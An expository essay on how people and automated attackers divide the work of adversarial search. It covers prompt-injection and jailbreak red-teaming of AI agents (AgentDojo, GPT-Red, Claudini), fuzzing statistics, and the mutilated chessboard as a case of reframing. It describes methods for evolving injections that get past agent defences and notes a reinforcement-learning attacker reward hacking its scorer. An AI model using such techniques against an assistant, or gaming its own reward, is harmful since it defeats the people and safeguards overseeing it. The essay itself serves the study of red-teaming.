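# What human creativity contributes to machine-assisted adversarial search

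## How an adversarial search works and who does which part

Adversarial search means looking for inputs that make a chosen system fail in a chosen way. The input might be a prompt that gets a language model to break its own rules, a malformed file that crashes a program, or an answer that gets a bot past a CAPTCHA. Criminals look for such inputs, and so do the people who build the systems, who want to find the weaknesses first. Attacking a system on its owner's behalf is called red-teaming. People and programs have long shared the work, and the usual account is that people come up with the new ideas and machines refine them.

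*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which human attackers and a program attacked the same system. The system was AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI assistant reads messages and calendar entries and acts on them. The assistant has a legitimate task, such as looking up who is coming to an event. The attacker controls one piece of the text the assistant will read, and wins if that text gets it to do something else, such as emailing a stranger. The human attackers, who had entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, typed their text into a box on a web page, watched the assistant's reasoning and actions, learned whether the attack had worked, and tried again. The program stored its earlier attempts. At each turn it gave a few of them to a language model, with notes on how they had done, had the model write new versions, and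 ran those against the assistant.

The target is the assistant and any defence around it. Each text is a candidate. The scorer is whatever judges a candidate. Here it was a check inside the simulation, with human judges for appeals because the check was sometimes wrong. The query budget is the number of times the attacker may try the target, which for the program was 800 per scenario.

Researchers define the attack success rate in different ways. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines it as the share of all inputs that produce a forbidden response. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works. The two measures can differ greatly. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed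 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a public site where users try to trick language models into, for example, revealing hidden information. Only 1.97% of the attempts worked, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on.

Repeated tries alone can make an attack succeed, so anyone who wants to credit an attacker with ingenuity has to subtract this effect first. If one try works with probability p, and tries are independent, then at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. The figure of 392 is from a published comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. It credited a new jailbreak method with 89% success against 31% for an older one, but the new method got the best of 392 responses to each request and the old one got a single response. Chouldechova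 and colleagues then put 160 supposedly forbidden requests to a Llama 2 model, undisguised, fifty times each, at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

### One loop for people and programs

Nasr and colleagues describe four quite different attackers with the same loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects which to keep, and updates whatever it will use in the next round.

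The attackers differ most in how they propose candidates. A gradient attacker needs access to the target's internals to calculate which change of token (a word or piece of a word) would push the model furthest towards the forbidden output. One such method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, about a quarter of a million in all, to produce a 20-token suffix. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes a candidate, reads the target's reply and the score, and writes another, five times per session. The evolutionary attacker, the program from the AgentDojo experiment, asks a language model to mutate earlier candidates. A person edits an old attempt or starts a new one with a role-play, a disguise or a different phrasing of the request.

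If a scorer returns only yes or no, a program can't tell which failed attempts came closer, and its search becomes random guessing. For the evolutionary attacker, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second model read the target's output and grade each candidate from 1 to 10. The human entrants got a richer signal by watching the assistant's reasoning. But a graded score can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. In one setting, the reinforcement-learning attacker could choose both the phrase that the target had to output and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to echo repetition, so this raised the score without really testing the defence.

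A simple selection rule is to keep only the top-scoring candidate. The evolutionary attacker instead sorted candidates into a grid by length and diversity and kept the best one in each cell, so that a single strong attack could not displace all the dissimilar ones. The human entrants kept whatever worked and then shortened it, because a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its token count, and the shortest one on each challenge won a $200 prize.

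The update step stores what the attacker learned from earlier attempts. The gradient attacker stores it only in the edited text. The reinforcement-learning attacker changes its own weights, so it carries what it learned from one session into others. The evolutionary attacker updates its database of past attempts but not the model that writes the mutations. People revise their beliefs about the target, which is the least visible kind of update and probably the one that "creativity" most often refers to.

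No step in this loop has to be done by a person. Nasr and colleagues note that in ordinary computer security, human ingenuity has remained the main source of new attacks, except where the attack requires only a fairly simple search. In work on fooling image classifiers, by contrast, the best method was usually for a person to write code that found the attacks.

### Four kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. The attacker is the user, who usually relies on rewording, fiction or indirection. A person or a machine then has to read the answer and decide whether it is actually harmful.

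Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) reserves the term for instructions that arrive through outside material such as web pages, files and tool descriptions. Wallace and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and also recognise a direct form, in which the user types the attack into the chat to override the developer. The AgentDojo attacks are indirect, so a victim may never see the injected text.

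Fuzzing means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs to find crashes. A typical fuzzer takes a valid file, changes some of its bytes, and keeps the variant if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. The scorer is fast and its results are hard to dispute, because it only checks whether the program crashed.

A CAPTCHA is a test, often distorted letters or a grid of pictures, that a website uses to keep bots out. Breaking one means getting a program to pass it often enough to be useful. The website scores each attempt, and it can limit the number of attempts by locking out a visitor who keeps failing.

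### Decisions outside the loop

Before an adversarial search can start, somebody has to choose what to attack, what will count as failure, and how to describe the candidates to look for. Even the most automated attackers start from such choices. GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained against defending models that were learning at the same time, writes its attacks without human help. But its makers decided that it could alter only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, and they set up checks that deny any reward to an attack that breaks those limits. For jailbreaks, they also threw out attacks that already contained the forbidden material and merely asked for a translation of it, since the attacker learns nothing new from them. Each of these rules changes what the search can find. Wallace and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may still find scenarios or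 whole classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

A definition of failure can be precise and still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of calling a response unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which a program could easily check but which has nothing to do with safety. Real definitions can also be flawed, though less obviously. The 160 requests in the team's resampling experiment came from an earlier study, where they were written to violate the usage policies of AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's actual policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. A search that uses such a list can therefore succeed repeatedly without finding anything wrong.

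How the task is described also matters, though how much is open to dispute. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions vary along thirteen dimensions. Some are a single sentence, while others run to several hundred words and include categories of harm and worked examples. They then kept the attacking model and its algorithm fixed and changed only the instructions. They rewrote five real instruction texts for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions, and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models.

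Some of the effects were large. On one heavily guarded model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, against about 5% when they named a narrower harm, apparently because naming the harm more explicitly triggered the model's refusals. Switching the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, not far below the 1.31 for switching the target model. Instructions with examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), but the examples appeared only with particular source texts, and with only five of those texts it is hard to tell whether the examples or the texts made the difference. Together, the four instruction properties in the statistical model explained only about 6% of the variance in outcomes.

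Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery" and that automation does not take humans out of the loop. The first point seems right, because an exercise cannot reveal harms that its instructions never pointed towards. The experiment does not fully support the second, because a language model rewrote the task to produce all 45 versions. The result shows that the framing of the task matters, but leaves open whether a person has to write it. Similarly, another language model drafted the standing instructions for the evolutionary attacker in AgentDojo, and someone then edited them by hand. The content of those instructions can matter a good deal. The attacker succeeded on 76% of scenarios with one target model against a defence called MELON, which reruns the assistant without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same actions. The success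 rate rose to 95% after Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of how MELON works.

### Creativity, judgement and labour

"Human creativity" is a loose name for what people add to an adversarial search, because it also covers at least two other things, judgement and labour. Creativity proper means supplying a new idea or a new way of framing the problem. Judgement is a sense of whether a result matters. Labour is eyesight, patience or plain effort that is cheaper to get from people than from machines, as when an attacker pays strangers to read CAPTCHAs, which requires no new ideas.

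A person's labour, judgement and creativity differ in what could replace them. More workers or more computing power can replace labour. Judgement requires someone who understands the consequences, but that need not be the person who thought of the attack. If the usual account is right, only creativity cannot be replaced in either of these ways.

Practitioners tend not to distinguish between the three. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025), drawing on Microsoft's red-teaming of more than 100 AI products, list as lessons that automation helps cover more of the risks and that the human element is crucial. That is surely true, but it doesn't establish which human element matters. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) is more specific about judgement. According to the studies it reviews, automation widens coverage but lacks the contextual nuance and ethical reasoning needed to identify real-world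 harms. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red-teaming as a form of labour and compares automating it with automating content moderation. The nearest thing to a claim about creativity comes from a practitioner quoted in *Organization Matters* (2025), who says that human experts must "perform the cold-start" in a field with no data, experience or template to build on. But those experts could be contributing knowledge of the field as much as invention.

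The same mixing affects the numbers. Mulla and colleagues illustrate the difference between people and programs with two sessions on different challenges. In one, a user got a model to reveal its secret on the twelfth attempt by recasting the request as a guessing game. In the other, an automated session succeeded on attempt 614 after trying hundreds of small variations. The gap in attempts may partly reflect difficulty, since 73% of users solved the first challenge and 42% solved the second. The split between manual and automated work is also unclear, because 187 of the 347 pairings of a user with a challenge that the study counts as automated also included manual sessions. In those cases, a person may have had the idea that the program then carried out.

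The AgentDojo competition has a related problem. Human entrants broke all 29 scenarios that they shared with the program, which broke 69% of them. But a scenario counted as broken if any entrant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the program had a single run. Some of the human margin surely comes from invention and some from more attempts with more starting points, but the totals don't show how much comes from each.

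Mulla and colleagues recommend a division of labour in which people use their creativity to devise the strategy and programs carry it out thoroughly. On this account, machines are good at local search, which improves a candidate by making small changes and keeping those that score better. People provide the framing shift, a change in how the problem is described that brings new candidates within reach. The account would be weakened if people lost their advantage when both sides had the same number of tries, or if programs began to produce attacks with semantic novelty, meaning a new idea and not merely new wording. The early evidence on the second point conflicts. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the output of their evolutionary attacker. Nine months later, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red had found a way to imitate the target's own reasoning in text,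 so that the target mistakes the attacker's plan for its own, and that this was independently novel when GPT-Red found it.

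## Local search: what it does well and where it stalls

The simplest local search is hill climbing. The attacker makes a small random change to one candidate and scores the result. If the new version scores higher, the attacker keeps it. If not, the attacker goes back to the old one and tries another change. The name comes from picturing every possible candidate as a spot on a map, with its score as the height of the ground. The attacker is like a climber in fog who can only test the ground nearby.

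Local search needs a score that rises as the search gets closer to its goal. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened will need about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries. A yes-or-no score gives no such partial feedback, so the search can only guess.

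Even with a graded score, a hill climber can get stuck on a local optimum, a candidate that beats all its neighbours but is not the best overall. Most searches of this kind assume that random changes to good solutions lead to better ones. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that this fails on "deceptive" problems, where a search can reach a better solution only by passing through low-scoring ones. For example, every small edit to a half-working role-play jailbreak might make it worse, while the attack that would succeed has a different premise, and a first draft of it would score below the current jailbreak. Standard remedies include making larger changes when progress stops and deliberately keeping dissimilar candidates. According to Mouret and Clune, these often help, but the searches still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions.

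### A language model that makes the changes

The evolutionary attacker that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo is a more elaborate local search with three components. The controller, an ordinary program, manages the database of past attempts. At each iteration it selects some of the best attempts and some random ones and passes them to the mutator, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) that writes eight new versions. The scorer tries each version on the assistant and returns a grade and written feedback, both of which may be passed to the mutator in later iterations.

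The mutator can take much longer steps than an ordinary hill climber. A fuzzer changes a few bytes at a time, whereas a language model can turn a polite request into a fake system log in one step. Nasr and colleagues saw the model try encodings, foreign languages, file formats, poems and several kinds of disguise without anyone suggesting them, although all of these were already in circulation. A candidate's neighbours therefore depend on what produces the changes, and with a language model they include most of the tricks people have written about.

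The grid in which the controller keeps its best candidates comes from Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm. Before the search starts, the user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, and divides each feature into ranges to form a grid. In one of their examples, the candidates are robot designs, performance is speed, and the features are height and weight. The algorithm looks for the fastest robot in each cell, such as the cell for tall, heavy robots. It starts by placing some random designs in the grid. Then it repeatedly picks a design from the grid at random, alters a copy, measures the copy's speed, height and weight, and puts the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower design.

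A slow robot survives as long as it is the fastest of its own kind. Its descendants may later land in a distant cell and outperform the robot there, so the search can pass through low-scoring designs that plain hill climbing would never accept. Mouret and Clune report that the algorithm often finds a better overall solution than searches that look only for the best one, though they present their experiments as preliminary.

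The grid protects variety only along the axes that somebody chose beforehand, which in the AgentDojo attack were length and diversity. One idea written at three lengths can occupy three cells, while two different ideas of the same length and similar diversity compete for one. So the grid preserves semantic novelty only as far as those features track it. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simple version with a single database. They found that MAP-Elites did better in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

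When local search succeeded, it usually did so quickly. It broke every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, with a median of 13 queries to the first success. It broke only 47% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini protected by spotlighting, a defence that marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it, and the successful runs needed a median of about 74 queries. Most runs levelled off after 100 to 200 of the 800 available queries, so the remaining 600 or more usually added very little.

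Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more if used for several parallel lines of search than for continuing one line longer. They also believe that several independent runs per scenario would achieve a high success rate even against GPT-5 Mini, because results varied a lot from run to run. One would expect this of a hill climber that gets stuck near its starting point. The benefit of multiple runs is still a guess, since the comparison used only one run per scenario.

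### Why image classifiers were easier to fool

Attacks on image classifiers rarely had this problem. An image is a long list of numbers, and an attacker can change each of them by an amount too small for anyone to notice. The classifier's output changes smoothly with these numbers, so an attacker with access to its internals can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction of change across all the pixels that most increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly takes a small step in that direction and pulls the image back if it has moved too far from the original. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 adjustable values, so there is nearly always some change that increases the error. A person can't see which values to change, and Nasr and colleagues recall that algorithms of this kind, which need little compute, broke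 defences far more reliably than any human could.

Text can't be changed gradually, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "invoice". A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but the smallest possible change to text is swapping one whole token for another, and the actual effect may be nothing like the prediction. Greedy Coordinate Gradient therefore uses the gradient only to list promising swaps, then tests them on the model to see which one helps, which is why it needs so many queries to find one short suffix.

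The attacker's goal is also harder to specify for a language model than for an image classifier. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) notes that an attacker altering an image maximizes the classifier's error while keeping the change small. A forbidden answer from a language model can take countless forms, so gradient attackers usually aim for a substitute, such as making the model begin its reply with a particular phrase, in the hope that it will go on to give the forbidden answer.

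For a time it was unclear whether text attacks failed because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed that the attacks were too weak for their low success rates to be good evidence of safety. They let two existing methods modify up to 30 tokens to make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. With the modified tokens placed after the question, the better method succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. They then built test cases in which they knew from brute force that a working input existed, and the leading attacks failed to find it. When they attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, small changes to the picture easily produced the forbidden output.

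In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) wrote that attacks on text require several orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in other domains, and asked whether better text optimizers would make language models as easy to attack as image classifiers. Meanwhile, people did well with personas, long conversations and social engineering, which are hard to express as an optimization objective, while gradient methods mostly produced gibberish.

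One response was to give up on gradients and search over whole sentences, as the AgentDojo attacker does. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapts to AI agents, is an earlier example. One language model writes several variations of a prompt, a second discards the off-topic ones before they use up any queries, and the rest go to the target. This method needs fewer queries than the gradient methods, and its attacks are readable.

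AI agents have recently improved gradient attacks on text a great deal. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 received 33 published attack algorithms, their past results and a scoring script with a fixed computing budget. Its job was to keep writing and testing new algorithms to find a better one. Its best algorithm worked on all 50 test instructions against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm after tuning. The attack only had to make the model print one chosen word, and it required full access to the model's internals. Within those limits, Nasr and colleagues' October 2025 description of gradient attacks on text as unreliable is out of date.

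Most of the agent's progress came from recombining parts of existing attacks, nearly all designed by people, and adjusting their settings. When the agent started with only Greedy Coordinate Gradient and an internet connection, its best algorithm ended with a loss (the error it was trying to minimize) of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. New ideas were rare, and they were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as disturbing the candidate after a long spell without improvement. The researchers also moved the agent to a different practice model whenever its progress levelled off. *Claudini* attributes the shortage of new ideas to the experimental set-up, in which the agent could judge an idea only by running a complete attack, and suggests that the limit probably isn't lasting.

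A practice task provides similar evidence. The algorithm had to find 15 tokens that would make a model output a random 10-token string. A plain instruction to repeat the string can do this without any optimization, but only one of the four agents tested, GPT-5.5, found this solution.

### What a bigger budget buys

An attacker whose search has stalled can keep trying. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, a hundred tries give a 9.5% chance of success, a thousand give about 63%, and three thousand give about 95%. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of tries at first, then flattens out near certainty. If p = 0, the chance is zero no matter how many tries the attacker makes.

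p is zero when the search has no way of producing the candidate. A program that can edit only the last 20 tokens of a message will never spread an attack over a long conversation. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so p may rarely be exactly zero for the AgentDojo attacker. But if the right idea turns up once in a billion samples, the chance of finding it in 800 queries is less than one in a million.

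The formula also helps explain the value of a graded score. While a hill climber is making progress, its later candidates start from better ones, so p rises and the search does better than the formula would predict from the original p. Once the climber is stuck, each further change is roughly another draw from the same neighbourhood, and p no longer improves.

A real target usually has many weaknesses, some much harder to find than others. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the computing power needed to find new ones grows. They ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. They then simulated larger clusters by dividing the time stamps in the recorded runs, so a discovery that took one machine six hours counts as taking two machines three hours. This assumes that machines share their discoveries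 instantly and without overhead, so scaling up would take more computing power than their figures show.

"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" reports that adding machines greatly speeds up finding the same flaws again. Crashes that took one machine almost six hours would take 512 machines less than a minute. But each doubling of the number of machines added only about the same number of new flaws within a fixed time, so finding steadily more of them required exponentially more machines. On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, this pattern accounted for more than 97% of the variation in how many were found.

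Their model applies the repeated-tries formula to every flaw separately and adds up the results. If the fuzzer hits flaw i with probability pᵢ per input, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Each term stays near zero until n approaches 1/pᵢ, then soon rises close to one. Suppose one flaw turns up once in 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. Then each doubling of n reveals roughly one more flaw. Böhme and Falk simulated a thousand flaws with probabilities spread out this way and got the same pattern as in their data. If only one flaw were left, or if all flaws were equally likely, the pattern would disappear.

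The simulation offers a possible explanation but does not prove it, and the data contain exceptions. In the longer AFL runs, three of six programs yielded even less than the rule predicts. In a fourth, the XML library libxml2, coverage suddenly jumped and then climbed steadily again.

The exponential increase in required computing power applies to an attacker who keeps using the same fuzzer. Security practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk objected that the difficulty of finding a flaw depends on the fuzzer, because one that uses a file format's grammar can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. In the sum, extra machines increase n, whereas a better way of generating candidates can increase many of the pᵢ at once and raise some of them above zero. Böhme and Falk agree and recommend smarter fuzzers over more machines. They measured only software, but the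 AgentDojo results look somewhat similar, with attacks succeeding within a few dozen queries in many scenarios and still failing after all 800 in others.

### Estimating what is left to find

It would help to know when a search is running out of new techniques. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts how Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good faced a version of this problem while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, and worked out how to estimate the probability of something that has not yet happened. If an attacker has collected n successful attacks, and f₁ techniques appear exactly once among them, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next successful attack uses a new technique is f₁/n.

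The reason is that if we set aside one of the n finds at random, its technique will be missing from the rest only if that technique appears once in the collection, which is true of f₁ of the n finds. With 10,000 finds and 12 techniques seen once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At that rate, the attacker should expect to need more than 800 further finds to get one that uses a new technique.

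Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, counting each input as a draw and each distinct path through the program as a kind of find. In his example, AFL was testing libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. After 12 hours it had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once. The estimate was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. AFL's display showed that the last new path was 18 minutes old, a misleading figure that might have persuaded someone to stop. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to one new path every 15 minutes, but AFL happened to have found one 31 seconds earlier, so the time since the last discovery was again misleading and might have encouraged them to continue.

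Böhme adds in a footnote that all such claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files with its particular set of changes. A low estimate is evidence that this search is nearly exhausted, but the target could still be highly vulnerable to a different search.

Even within the space that a search can reach, the estimate assumes that every find is an independent draw from one fixed distribution and that finding one kind of attack doesn't lead to finding others. Somebody also has to decide which attacks count as the same technique, and a finer classification usually produces more techniques seen only once, which raises the estimate.

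An attacker that learns from its results violates the first assumption by design. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that when a fuzzer adapts, the probability of hitting a particular error rises over time. Estimates that ignore this substantially understate the remaining risk, and an engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety. The libjpeg-turbo runs contain a small example. Ten minutes in, a related formula predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but it covered 83.3%.

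Discoveries that occur together push the error in the opposite direction. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, imagine a program in which the hundredth run enters a long, unexplored branch and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021, so f₁/n is 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, which gives an estimate of 3%. On real programs, this correction reduced the typical error to a fifth. A prompt that combined three new techniques would distort a count of jailbreaks in the same way.

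For the AgentDojo attacker, the first problem is probably more serious. Its controller feeds the mutator some of the best past attempts, so a collection of 10,000 successes could consist largely of descendants of a few early ones, much like mode collapse in trained attackers. An estimate of 0.12% would then mostly reflect how similar the attacks were to one another. It would give no information about attacks from a fresh run, or from a person with another idea of how the target works, because those would come from a different distribution.

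## Framing shifts: when the description of the problem has to change

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black posed a puzzle known as the mutilated chessboard. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied the puzzle for decades because the obvious approach fails and describing the problem differently solves it almost at once.

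The obvious approach is to put down dominoes and rearrange them. There are 12,988,816 ways to cover an undamaged chessboard, so nobody will get through the possibilities on the damaged one by hand. A hill climber that scores each arrangement by the number of covered squares can fit 30 dominoes on the board, but the two squares left over are never side by side, so no rearrangement makes room for the last domino.

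Counting colours shows that dominoes can't cover the board. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, wherever it lies, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each. This argument rules out every placement at once and works for a board of any size.

Shmuel Winograd found a proof that does not use colour. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must stick out into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so an odd number of vertical dominoes stick out into the third, and so on down the board. There are seven boundaries between rows, and the sum of seven odd numbers is odd, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same reasoning about columns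 makes the number of horizontal dominoes odd. The total number of dominoes is therefore even, but a covering needs 31, so no covering exists.

Both proofs depend on a framing shift, from where the dominoes go to what must be true of their totals. In the puzzle, the new description proves that there is nothing to find, whereas an attacker usually wants a description that helps find a working candidate. Someone still moving dominoes around can't tell which of these situations they are in.

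### What leads people to the new description

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave people the puzzle on four versions of the board in *In Search of Insight* (1990). One was blank, and the others marked alternating squares with colours, with the words "black" and "pink", or with the words "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank one and needed fewer hints from the experimenters. The other two groups fell in between. "Bread" and "butter" give no more information than the colours, but they are a familiar pair, which presumably makes it easier to notice that every domino covers one of each.

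Kaplan and Simon also thought that successful solvers looked for whatever stayed the same across their failed attempts. On the chessboard, the two leftover squares always have the same colour, and solvers can discover this key fact by looking back over the attempts that failed.

Psychologists disagree about what happens when a person's description of a problem changes. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* calls Kaplan and Simon's position the "nothing special" approach. On this view, insight problems are hard only because the search space is huge or poorly defined, and they get easier when the crucial features stand out. Representational change theory, which *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* traces to Stellan Ohlsson, puts more weight on how people first perceive a problem. In this theory, people group the problem's elements into chunks and use prior knowledge to add constraints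 that the problem doesn't impose, and they have to undo some of this before they can make progress.

The chessboard experiment doesn't decide between the two theories, since better labels should help under either one. It also leaves out the hardest part of a framing shift, which is finding the feature that matters. The experimenters already knew that feature and printed it on three of the boards, so the results are better evidence of how people use a good cue than of how they find one unaided.

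### The same puzzle for a machine

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the mutilated chessboard as a "tough nut" for programs that prove theorems. The standard test today uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values to a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Each variable represents one possible domino position. The formula's individual requirements, called clauses, ensure that at least one domino covers each square and that no two dominoes overlap. A 20 by 20 board needs only 760 variables and 2,552 clauses.

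Most SAT solvers rely on resolution, which combines two clauses that disagree about one variable. From "A or x" and "B or not x", it derives "A or B". *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution* (Alekhnovich, 2004) proves that the shortest resolution proof for this puzzle grows exponentially with the size of the board. A better search strategy can't overcome this, because resolution has no short proof to find. In *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026), the solver Kissat produced a proof of more than 65 million clauses for a board of only 20 by 20.

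A new description of a problem helps a searcher only if its methods can use it. Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019) point out in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* that giving a solver the colours of the squares isn't enough. The formula could require at least one domino on each square of one colour and at most one on each square of the other. A method that can add inequalities would quickly conclude that there must be at least 32 dominoes and at most 30, but resolution would still need an exponentially long proof because it can't add them efficiently.

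Heule and colleagues used a stronger proof system called PR, for propagation redundancy. Resolution can add a clause only if it follows from the existing ones. PR can also add a clause that rules out some solutions, as long as at least one remains if there were any to begin with. For example, two horizontal dominoes, one above the other, cover the same two-by-two block as two vertical dominoes side by side. So if a full covering exists with the horizontal pair, another exists with the vertical pair, and the solver can forbid the horizontal pair everywhere. It can also forbid a horizontal domino directly above two vertical ones, because moving the horizontal domino below them covers the same squares.

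This makes the proof much shorter. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary solver that reaches a dead end with 30 dominoes on the board learns a clause that rules out a pattern of 14 of them. The PR clauses for stacked pairs rule out patterns of just two. After Heule and colleagues had forbidden both two-domino patterns across the board, an ordinary solver could complete the proof. They produced a proof for the 50 by 50 board in about a second, whereas no entrant in a 2018 solver competition had solved the 20 by 20 board within 5,000 seconds.

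### Who made the framing shift?

People and a solver both contributed to the short proofs, in alternating steps. People invented the PR system, and a modified version of the solver Lingeling used it to generate proofs, which were long and not very good. The researchers read these proofs and noticed a few very short clauses. They worked out that these clauses swapped one pair of dominoes for another, saw that the swap worked everywhere, and wrote a program to apply it. The resulting proofs were far smaller than the solver's own.

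The argument about swapping dominoes first appeared in a program's output, and people recognised its value. People alone made the larger change, from a system that can derive only logical consequences to one that can also argue "without loss of generality".

*Encoding Redundancy for Satisfaction-Driven Clause Learning*, a companion paper by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, describes a solver called SaDiCaL that automates more of the process. Before each decision, SaDiCaL builds a small side formula to check whether it can safely discard its current partial placement. With an older version of this check, it failed on all four boards in the comparison, even with an hour for each. With a new version, it solved the 15 by 15 board in 13 seconds and the 18 by 18 board in 44. The solver was given no information about stacked dominoes, and the same check worked on two other families of formulas that are hard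 for resolution. But people had designed the check and tuned the solver to favour choices that tended to produce short clauses.

Other methods got further with different mixes of human and machine work. In *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver*, Bryant and Heule (2021) used decision diagrams, which store large sets of possibilities compactly, and stressed that they did not reformulate the puzzle. Scanning column by column eventually let their approach handle boards up to 128 by 128. Some stalled searches evidently need better bookkeeping and a sensible order of work more than a new idea.

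Giving the machine a version of the colour argument has let it handle the largest boards so far. Bryant and colleagues assign a total to each boundary between columns. On a board of even size whose missing corners are white, each horizontal domino that crosses a boundary adds 1 to that boundary's total if its left half is on white and subtracts 1 if it is on black. The first column has one more black square than white, and vertical dominoes cover equal numbers of each, so the total at the first boundary must be −1. The total stays the same across every complete column. But the last column also lacks a white square, so the total at the final boundary must be +1, which is a contradiction. The proof needs only the remainder of each total after division by 3, since that is enough to distinguish −1 from +1.

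With this argument, proofs stay under a million clauses up to a board size of 140. The method scales past 1,000, though checking the proofs independently becomes impractical well before that. The researchers chose what the program counts. In *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, Paulson checks the colour proof with the proof assistant Isabelle and draws much the same conclusion, calling the exercise an object lesson in choosing a formalization at the right level of abstraction.

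### Is a framing shift just search one level up?

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between two kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Exploratory creativity finds new things within a space of possibilities defined by rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, and so the space. Her example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring when the accepted theory allowed only chains. She considered transformation the more significant kind.

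Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turned this into a formal model. It starts with a universe U of all possible concepts. A rule set R defines the space, so that

C = {x in U : R accepts x}.

A traversal strategy T determines which concepts the searcher moves to next, given those it already has. An evaluation E determines which concepts are valuable. In an adversarial search, U might contain every possible input, R would pick out the inputs the attacker regards as candidates, T would be the way the attacker proposes and selects them, and E would be the scorer.

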